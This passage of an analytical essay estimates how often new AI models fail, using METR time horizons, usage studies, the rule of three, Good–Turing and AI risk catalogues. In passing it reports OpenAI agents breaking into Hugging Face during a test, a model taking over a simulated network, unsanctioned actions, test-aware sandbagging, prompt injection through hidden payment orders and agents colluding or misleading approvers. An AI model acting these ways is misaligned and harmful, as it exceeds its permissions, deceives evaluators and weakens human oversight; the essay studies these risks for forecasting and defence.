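The break-in at Hugging Face two months later is harder to reconcile with their argument. OpenAI's agents got access to Hugging Face's systems through their own skill, so capability led to power without anyone deciding to grant it. The break-in also happened during an internal test, when an unreliable system's faults should show up safely. The list in *At a glance* runs to August 2026 and includes no essay devoted to the incident.

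Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI's weak isolation gave its agents more power than the company intended. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by specialists at the SANS Internet Storm Center, supports part of that reply. The specialists found the attacker's speed and autonomy new but its techniques familiar, and they advise isolating anything that runs code and monitoring the credentials that let an intruder gain further access. Those precautions are old, but the amount of isolation a test needs depends on the model being tested, so a barrier that contains one generation of AI may not contain the next.

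Relying on permissions also requires someone to control them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment.

Having a person approve an agent's actions is another control, and how well it works depends partly on how persuasive models become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a model outdid professional canvassers, does not settle whether that prediction is right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

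In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he doubts that careful operation will be enough for the far more capable systems that developers are trying to build.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon shows more clearly what changes with the model. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

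The curve has the form

odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original study in 2025 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 60 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. Since 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, and 60 divided by 15 is also 4, b is about 1. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on those that take a person about 36 seconds. A company that needs 99% of its payments to be right therefore learns little from a 50% horizon.

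| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew more than 270-fold in three years. If b stayed at 1, GPT-4 would complete an eight-hour task less than 1% of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 60%. METR gives the models tools and runs them as agents, so tools alone cannot explain the gap. Better harnesses may account for some of it.

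METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take a person longer than that, so when a model solves nearly all the shorter ones, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to half. One or two long tasks can then move the estimate by many hours. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The table's figure for GPT-5 predates the correction, so it may be slightly high.

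Security tests also show differences between models. Willison reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, the set of exercises OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same access to AISI's simulated corporate network, but only Mythos Preview took it over. In these cases, the access existed before a model was capable enough to make it hazardous.

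### The dispute over sudden abilities

A steady rise in time horizons would be reassuring if dangerous abilities also developed steadily. For several years researchers disagreed about whether they do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many tasks on which small models did little better than chance and large ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

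Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives no partial credit, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it will succeed 59% of the time. An apparent jump in the score may therefore reflect steady growth in skill. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly.

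Later work gave each side some support. Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. But Ruan and colleagues (2024) used smaller models' results on many tests to predict several abilities that others had called emergent. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do the task without that training. In some cases, their predictions were accurate for models with four times as much computing power.

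Some jumps are therefore predictable, but only by people who know which ability to look for. The scoring explanation is also less reassuring about hazards than about exams, because harm is often all or nothing, like the takeover of AISI's simulated network. Counting the separate steps of an attack gives earlier warning, but only if defenders have thought of that attack.

### How often the models and their tasks change

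Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A company that stays with one developer will see fewer changes, because the lead often passes from one developer to another. The company may also keep using an older model after a new one comes out.

Many releases do not bring a new kind of work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and its account of the model suggests that the main benefit for many customers was lower cost. Customers who use it for the same tasks with the same permissions are like an airline that replaces a 767 with a 787 on the same route. Airlines also bought the 787 largely because it burned less fuel. The new model may still have defects of its own, as the 787 did.

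Lower cost can still increase harm by increasing use. If a price cut leads customers to run three times as many tasks, and the failure rate per task stays the same, they will have three times as many failures. They may also start with familiar jobs and then give the model ones that were previously too expensive to automate, as an airline might fly a new aircraft on an old route before putting it on a new one.

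Published usage studies give a rough idea of how quickly the tasks change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, sorted messages from the consumer version of ChatGPT by topic. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
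| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

The increases add up to 19 percentage points, so about a fifth of the mix moved from one topic to another in a year. OpenAI released several models in that time, including its first reasoning models, so the change from one release to the next was probably smaller. One increase is clearly linked to a new capability, as use for images rose sharply after OpenAI added a better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Technical help may have fallen partly because programmers had moved to other products, which this study did not cover.

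Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people work with Claude as well as what they ask about. The share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly eight months to August 2025. Anthropic released new models in that period, but users may also have learned to trust them more. A broader measure of delegation then fell from 49% of conversations in August to 45% in November.

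A comparison in the same research suggests that delegation depends more on the setting than on the model. In August 2025, 49% of conversations in the Claude app involved delegation, while the figure for businesses using Claude through its programming interface was 77%. Both groups had access to much the same models. This gap was larger than any change in the app over the previous months, although the businesses also had different work to do.

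These figures describe broad kinds of use, and a new hazard could involve far too small a share of use to show up in them. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. A dangerous new use that made up 0.01% of them would amount to 1.8 million messages a week without visibly changing the table. The studies also predate the agents of 2026, which can take thousands of actions after a single request.

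Premise 3 ties both new capabilities and new tasks to the arrival of a new AI generation. On this evidence, the two often arrive separately. Most work stays much the same when the model changes, so a count of 17 new leaders greatly overstates how often the tasks changed. The count also leaves out every time a company gave its existing model access to its email or bank, and no one has published a count of those cases.

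## What can be estimated without an operating history

Suppose the company's accounts model has paid 3,000 invoices and never sent money to the wrong account. (The company's figures are invented in this and all later examples.) The managers want to know how often it will fail in future. The clean record rules out high failure rates but does not show that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

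### The rule of three

If each payment fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n payments without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

The forecaster looks for the failure rate p at which a run of n clean payments would happen only one time in 20. For large n, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean payments, it gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the company would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure by now.

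The true rate may be far below this limit, so the limit is not a best estimate. To lower it to 1 in a million, the company would need 3 million clean payments, which would take nearly 58 years at 1,000 invoices a week. The leading AI model has recently changed about every seven weeks, and in that time the company would pay 7,000 invoices, enough for a limit of about 1 in 2,300. If 1,000 similar companies pooled their records, they would reach 3 million payments in three weeks, which is a practical argument for the shared reporting that aviation uses.

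The rule also shows how little some real test records prove. In AISI's security exercise with seven models, five took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs between them, which gives an upper limit of about 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of its 35 runs, or about 3%, so the clean record doesn't show that those five were any safer than Sol. Even the 7% limit assumes that all five models behave alike. With about nine runs each, the limit for any one of them is nearer 30%.

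Two things can make a record weaker than its length suggests. One is that the uses may not be independent. If the company's 3,000 invoices came from only 20 suppliers, and the danger is a dishonest supplier who hides payment orders in every invoice, the company has really made 20 trials. The limit is then about 14% of suppliers. The other is that people may miss failures. If staff notice only a fraction d of wrong payments, the limit becomes

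3 / (n × d),

so a company that notices half of them can claim only 1 in 500. Airlines rarely face this problem with crashes, but a payment to a plausible account may go unnoticed for months.

Before the first payment, the record is empty, so it is compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. Records of other work do not help if that work could never have triggered the fault. For example, Ariane 4's flights could not have triggered the overflow that occurred on Ariane 5.

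Some formulas give a number even then. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, estimates the probability of a failure on the next use as

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

where s is the number of failures so far. After 3,000 clean payments it gives 1 in 3,002, which is sensible. Before the first payment it gives 1 in 2, which no company would believe of a system it was about to connect to its bank. The half comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely. A forecaster who started from a different assumption would get a different answer, and there would be no data to choose between them. The estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of the model, clerks' mistakes in the same work, and the controls that the company has in place.

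### Old and new tasks together

A new AI model usually does a mixture of tasks, some with a long record and some with none. A forecaster can estimate the two groups separately and then combine them. If a share w of the tasks is new,

overall rate = (1 − w) × old rate + w × new rate.

Suppose 95% of a model's tasks are old and fail once in a million, while 5% are new and fail once in 10,000. The overall rate is

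0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.00000595,

or about six failures per million tasks, six times the old rate. The new tasks are a twentieth of the work but cause 84% of the failures.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, because nobody has a record for those tasks. The table varies this rate and keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Guessed failure rate of the new tasks | Failures per 100 million tasks | Multiple of the old rate | Share of failures from new tasks |
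|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, as for old tasks | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 145 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 595 | 6 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,095 | 51 | 98% |

The forecaster's answer varies about fiftyfold even though the old rate is known exactly, and better data on the old tasks would hardly help. If the new rate is 1 in 10,000, doubling the old rate would raise the total by 16%, while doubling the new rate would raise it by 84%. When 5% of tasks are new, they cause most of the failures if they fail more than 19 times as often as the old ones.

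The overall failure rate also depends on the share of tasks that are new. If the new tasks fail once in 10,000, the overall rate is about twice the old rate when they make up 1% of the work and about 21 times the old rate when they make up 20%. The published usage studies give only a rough indication of this share, because they track broad topics.

The share of new tasks can also change while the model stays the same. A cautious company might begin with 5% new tasks, measure six failures per million, and then let new tasks grow to half of the work. Its overall rate would rise to about 50 per million. The average it measured would then be far too low, but separate rates for old and new tasks would still be correct.

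These rates also ignore how serious each failure is. A wrong answer about an invoice may waste a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a wrong payment can lose the whole sum. If each failure on a new task cost ten times as much as one on an old task, the new tasks in the example would cause 98% of the losses.

### The chance of an unseen category

The split of tasks gives a number of failures but not their kind. A forecaster may also want to know whether the next incident will belong to a category that nobody has recorded. There is a method for this, which Alan Turing devised while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

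the number of categories seen exactly once / the total number of incidents.

If a record contains 200 incidents, and 12 categories contain only one incident each, the chance that the next incident falls in a category not yet seen is about 12/200, or 6%.

Removing one incident from the record of 200 removes its category only if that incident is the only one in the category. This is true of 12 incidents, or 6%. The next incident should therefore have about a 6% chance of belonging to a new category, provided it comes from the same source as the others.

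The estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents. Merging the 12 single-incident categories into broader ones until only 4 incidents had their own category would lower the estimate to 2%. Dividing the same 200 incidents until 40 had their own category would raise it to 20%, and giving every incident its own category would raise it to 100%. A forecaster therefore has to set the sorting rule before counting, for example by using the working test's causal paths and controls.

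The condition about the source is a bigger difficulty, because premise 3 denies it. If a new AI generation takes on tasks that no earlier one performed, its incidents come partly from a new source. The two calculations can be combined to show how much this matters. In the earlier example, 84% of failures came from new tasks and 16% from old ones. Suppose the 6% still applies to the old tasks, but half of the failures on new tasks belong to unseen categories. The chance for the next incident is then

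0.16 × 6% + 0.84 × 50% ≈ 43%.

If only a tenth of the failures on new tasks belonged to unseen categories, the chance would be about 9%. The 6% comes from the old record, but that record provides no evidence on whether the share of new-task failures in unseen categories should be a tenth or a half.

The method is more useful after a release, as a check on premise 3. If the source has not changed, about 6% of later incidents should fall outside the categories in the original record, or about three of the first 50 incidents with the new model. Twelve such incidents would be very hard to explain by chance, and would give the forecaster good reason to think the source had changed. If there were only two or three, the old record would probably still be a fair guide to the kinds of incident to expect, though not to how often they happen.

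### Growing lists of AI hazards

The rapid growth of lists of AI hazards might seem to be direct evidence for premise 4. The largest list, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from other people's published classifications of AI risks, called frameworks. According to *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025), the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, and by December 2025 there were more than 1,700. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

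The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of the most serious security risks in software. Its list for applications built on language models always has ten entries. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) added a separate top ten for agents, which more than 100 experts helped to write.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a system or stealing data. The catalogue listed 30 techniques in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that the number rose from 66 in October 2025 to 84 in November. Release notes from the security company ThreatConnect give a count of 97 for a later version.

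| List | Earlier count | Later count | Broader headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | About 770 risk categories (August 2024) | 1,725 risks (March 2026) | 23 subdomains in December 2024, 24 now |
| OWASP, language models | 10 entries (2025 edition) | 10 entries (2026 edition) | None |
| OWASP, agents | No list | 10 entries (December 2025) | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | 30 techniques (June 2021) | 97 techniques (version 5.5.0) | 16 tactics in both versions |

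The MIT and MITRE lists gained many detailed entries, but their broader headings hardly changed. We would expect this if people were mostly finding more examples of known kinds of danger and describing them in more detail. Similarly, the official list of aviation accident categories came to cover drones without a new heading.

The MIT database grew partly because its researchers read more documents, including old ones. The 13 they added in December 2024 came out between 2018 and 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). The researchers also record each risk as the original document presents it, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that writers on AI use different words for the same concern, so one danger can appear several times. The growth depends heavily on which documents the researchers add. Nine documents brought in about 600 categories in April 2025,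 and another nine brought in about 200 in December 2025.

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework in the original review missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. The database would therefore have kept growing for a while even if AI had stopped changing in 2024.

ATLAS had more contributors as well as more to describe. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), written by MITRE staff, attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies to a project with 16 companies, including banks and security firms. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases. Attackers are unlikely to have invented 18 techniques between October and November 2025, so much of that jump must reflect when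 MITRE's staff and partners wrote them down.

Some of the agent techniques came from an existing list. The security company Zenity says it worked with MITRE to adapt entries from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open catalogue based partly on Zenity's research. At least one agent entry is an older one with a new name. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "AI Agent Tool Invocation" replaces "LLM Plugin Compromise".

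Counting entries can also miss changes. All ten entries in OWASP's 2026 list for language models continue entries from 2025, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary. But the entry for prompt injection, the attack behind the hidden payment order, now also covers instructions hidden in images and sound, and instructions that stay in a model's memory after a conversation ends. Because the list always has ten places, OWASP can add a new danger only by widening an entry or dropping one.

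The agent list includes dangers that would have made little sense for a chat model working alone. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes two of them. One is cascading failures, in which an agent's error spreads to other agents connected to it. The other is human-agent trust exploitation, in which an agent's polished explanation misleads a person into approving something harmful. These match two hazards that the evidence from 2026 supports, coordination among agents and persuasion of the people who check them. One of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also covers multi-agent risks, such as collusion.

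The growth of the lists is therefore only weak evidence for premise 4. To learn more, someone would have to apply the working test to each new entry. The test would count only entries whose path to harm needs a new capability and gets past existing controls, and that count would be much smaller than 1,725.

### Experts' rankings and recorded incidents

OWASP's 2026 edition also shows how far a list of dangers can differ from a record of incidents. For the first time, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with real incidents. According to Invicti, the incidents came from public vulnerability databases. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail for OWASP to classify. The final ranking gives the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

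The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. The experts ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record.

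OWASP may well be right about prompt injection, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many attacks companies had faced and how many their controls had stopped, which the databases don't show. The ranking of "excessive agency" is easier to explain, because the vote and the incidents both supported moving it from sixth place to third. This category covers models with more tools, permissions or freedom to act than they need.

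The collection also shows a practical limit of Good–Turing. If investigators sorted the 6,639 incidents into ten broad categories, each category would almost certainly contain many incidents. Because no category would contain exactly one, the estimated chance of an unseen category would be zero, however strange some of the incidents were. OWASP also could not classify 1,075 incidents, about 14% of the total, and some of those may have been the unusual ones a forecaster would want to know about.

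### Testing before release

A developer can make up for a missing record partly by creating one before release. For known hazards, this can be much more efficient than waiting. Suppose testers give the accounts model 1,000 invoices, each with a hidden payment order, and it obeys none of them. By the rule of three, it obeys fewer than 0.3% of such orders. If 1 in 10,000 real invoices contains one, the model will make fewer than

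0.003 × 0.0001 = 0.0000003

wrong payments per invoice for this reason, or about 1 in 3.3 million. Ordinary use would take 10 million clean invoices to support the same claim.

This calculation requires the rate of attacks, which the test does not measure and the company has to estimate from other evidence. It also assumes that real attacks resemble the testers' attacks, which the test does not establish. They may not, because fraudsters can try many versions of a hidden order and keep using the one that works. GS Yuasa's nail test misled Boeing about the 787's battery even though nobody was trying to make the battery fail.

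Tests also provide less evidence when a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials, and the model recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 300 trials provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised every trial, none would provide such evidence. Testers also do not know what share of the trials the model recognised. Its written reasoning gives some clues, but it may be incomplete or wrong.

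The error can go in either direction. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so the cars looked cleaner than they were. An AI model might similarly hide a dangerous ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. But a model might also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt, as two newer models may have done in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. A forecaster who finds signs that a model recognized a test therefore has to widen the estimate in both directions rather than just raise it.

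Testers can reduce the problem by making trials more realistic, for example by replaying records of real work with one detail changed. A company could also run the new model alongside its clerks for a month, letting it propose payments without making any, and compare its proposals with what the clerks paid. The invoices would be real, so there would be little to indicate a test, although the model might detect that its payments never went through.

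Both methods work best for hazards that someone has already thought of. Hiding payment orders in invoices shows testers whether the model obeys them, but not whether two copies of the model would agree to approve each other's payments. Testers can find this out only by letting the copies work together and looking for anything odd.

### Searching for unknown risks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how far 12 AI developers' published policies on severe risks commit the companies to looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. The researchers scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

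The criterion on unknown risks called for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a system without a fixed list of faults. Every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of risk. Most policies covered two to four known areas, such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons, and few gave reasons for leaving others out.

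The companies did poorly on other criteria too, though not as badly. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 policies on each criterion would have scored 54%, but it would have gained almost nothing on unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised rather than what they did. They note that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but they gave no credit for it because the policy they assessed did not mention it. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, too late for the study. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's third-placed policy. Their standard was deliberately ambitious, and they say low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

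A company could commit staff and time to an open-ended search for new kinds of failure before each release, and publish what they found. It could not commit to a reliable method of finding them because, according to AISI, nobody yet knows one. A company that made the more limited commitment in writing would still have scored higher than any of the 12.

Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot rely on learning from accidents as older industries did, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because capabilities may improve before safeguards exist. Aviation's history gives some support to the first reason. After the Comet crashes, airlines could ground the aircraft while engineers looked for the cause, but this approach works only if taking the technology out of use stops the damage. A company could switch off a faulty accounts model to prevent further errors, but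 switching off a model would not stop a novel pathogen that had already spread.

A forecaster can use a clean safety report to limit the estimated rate of a hazard only if the developer tested for it. If a developer tested for hidden payment orders 1,000 times and found no failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If the developer never searched for unknown hazards, the number of tests is zero and the rule gives no limit, even though the report lists no such hazards.

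### Using the aircraft record

Aircraft accident rates are measured per flight and cannot be converted into failures per invoice processed by an AI model. But a forecaster can use the ratio between the failure rates of new and established aircraft types. If a new type has more failures in its first years than an established one on the same routes, the forecaster can allow for a similar proportional rise when a new AI model takes over its predecessor's tasks. The absolute rate has to come from the predecessor's record.

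Suppose the old model failed once in a million on its tasks, and the forecaster guesses that a new model's defects will triple that at first. If the company uses the new model for exactly the same work with the same permissions, the estimate is three failures per million, and no other calculation is needed. If 5% of the tasks are new and fail once in 10,000, the estimate becomes

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.85 failures per million.

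Without the tripling, the estimate would have been 5.95, so the allowance for defects adds about a third. At this size, the allowance matters less than the guess about new tasks. If new defects raised the old tasks' failure rate more than about fivefold, the old tasks would again cause most of the failures.

The aviation evidence does not determine that ratio precisely, because Boeing's and Airbus's charts do not show individual aircraft types in their early years. A forecaster could reasonably start with a range, such as from no increase to a tenfold increase, and narrow it using data from the new model's first weeks. Old tasks are frequent, so these data accumulate quickly.

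The forecaster should give the estimate for new tasks its own range and report it separately, so that readers can see how much of the total is guesswork. The estimate can start from test results and people's record in similar work. It should also cover anything an agent does without being asked, even if the company has assigned the agent only old tasks. As uses accumulate, the forecaster can use the rule of three to lower the top of the range. After 3,000 uses without a failure, a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 is implausible, and after 30,000, so is one above 1 in 10,000.

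Once the accounts model has paid invoices for a year and the company has counted its mistakes, the next model will take over a task with a record of errors, much as the 787 took over the 767's routes. The aircraft comparison will then apply to paying invoices too, and the forecaster will need a separate guess only for tasks no earlier model has done.
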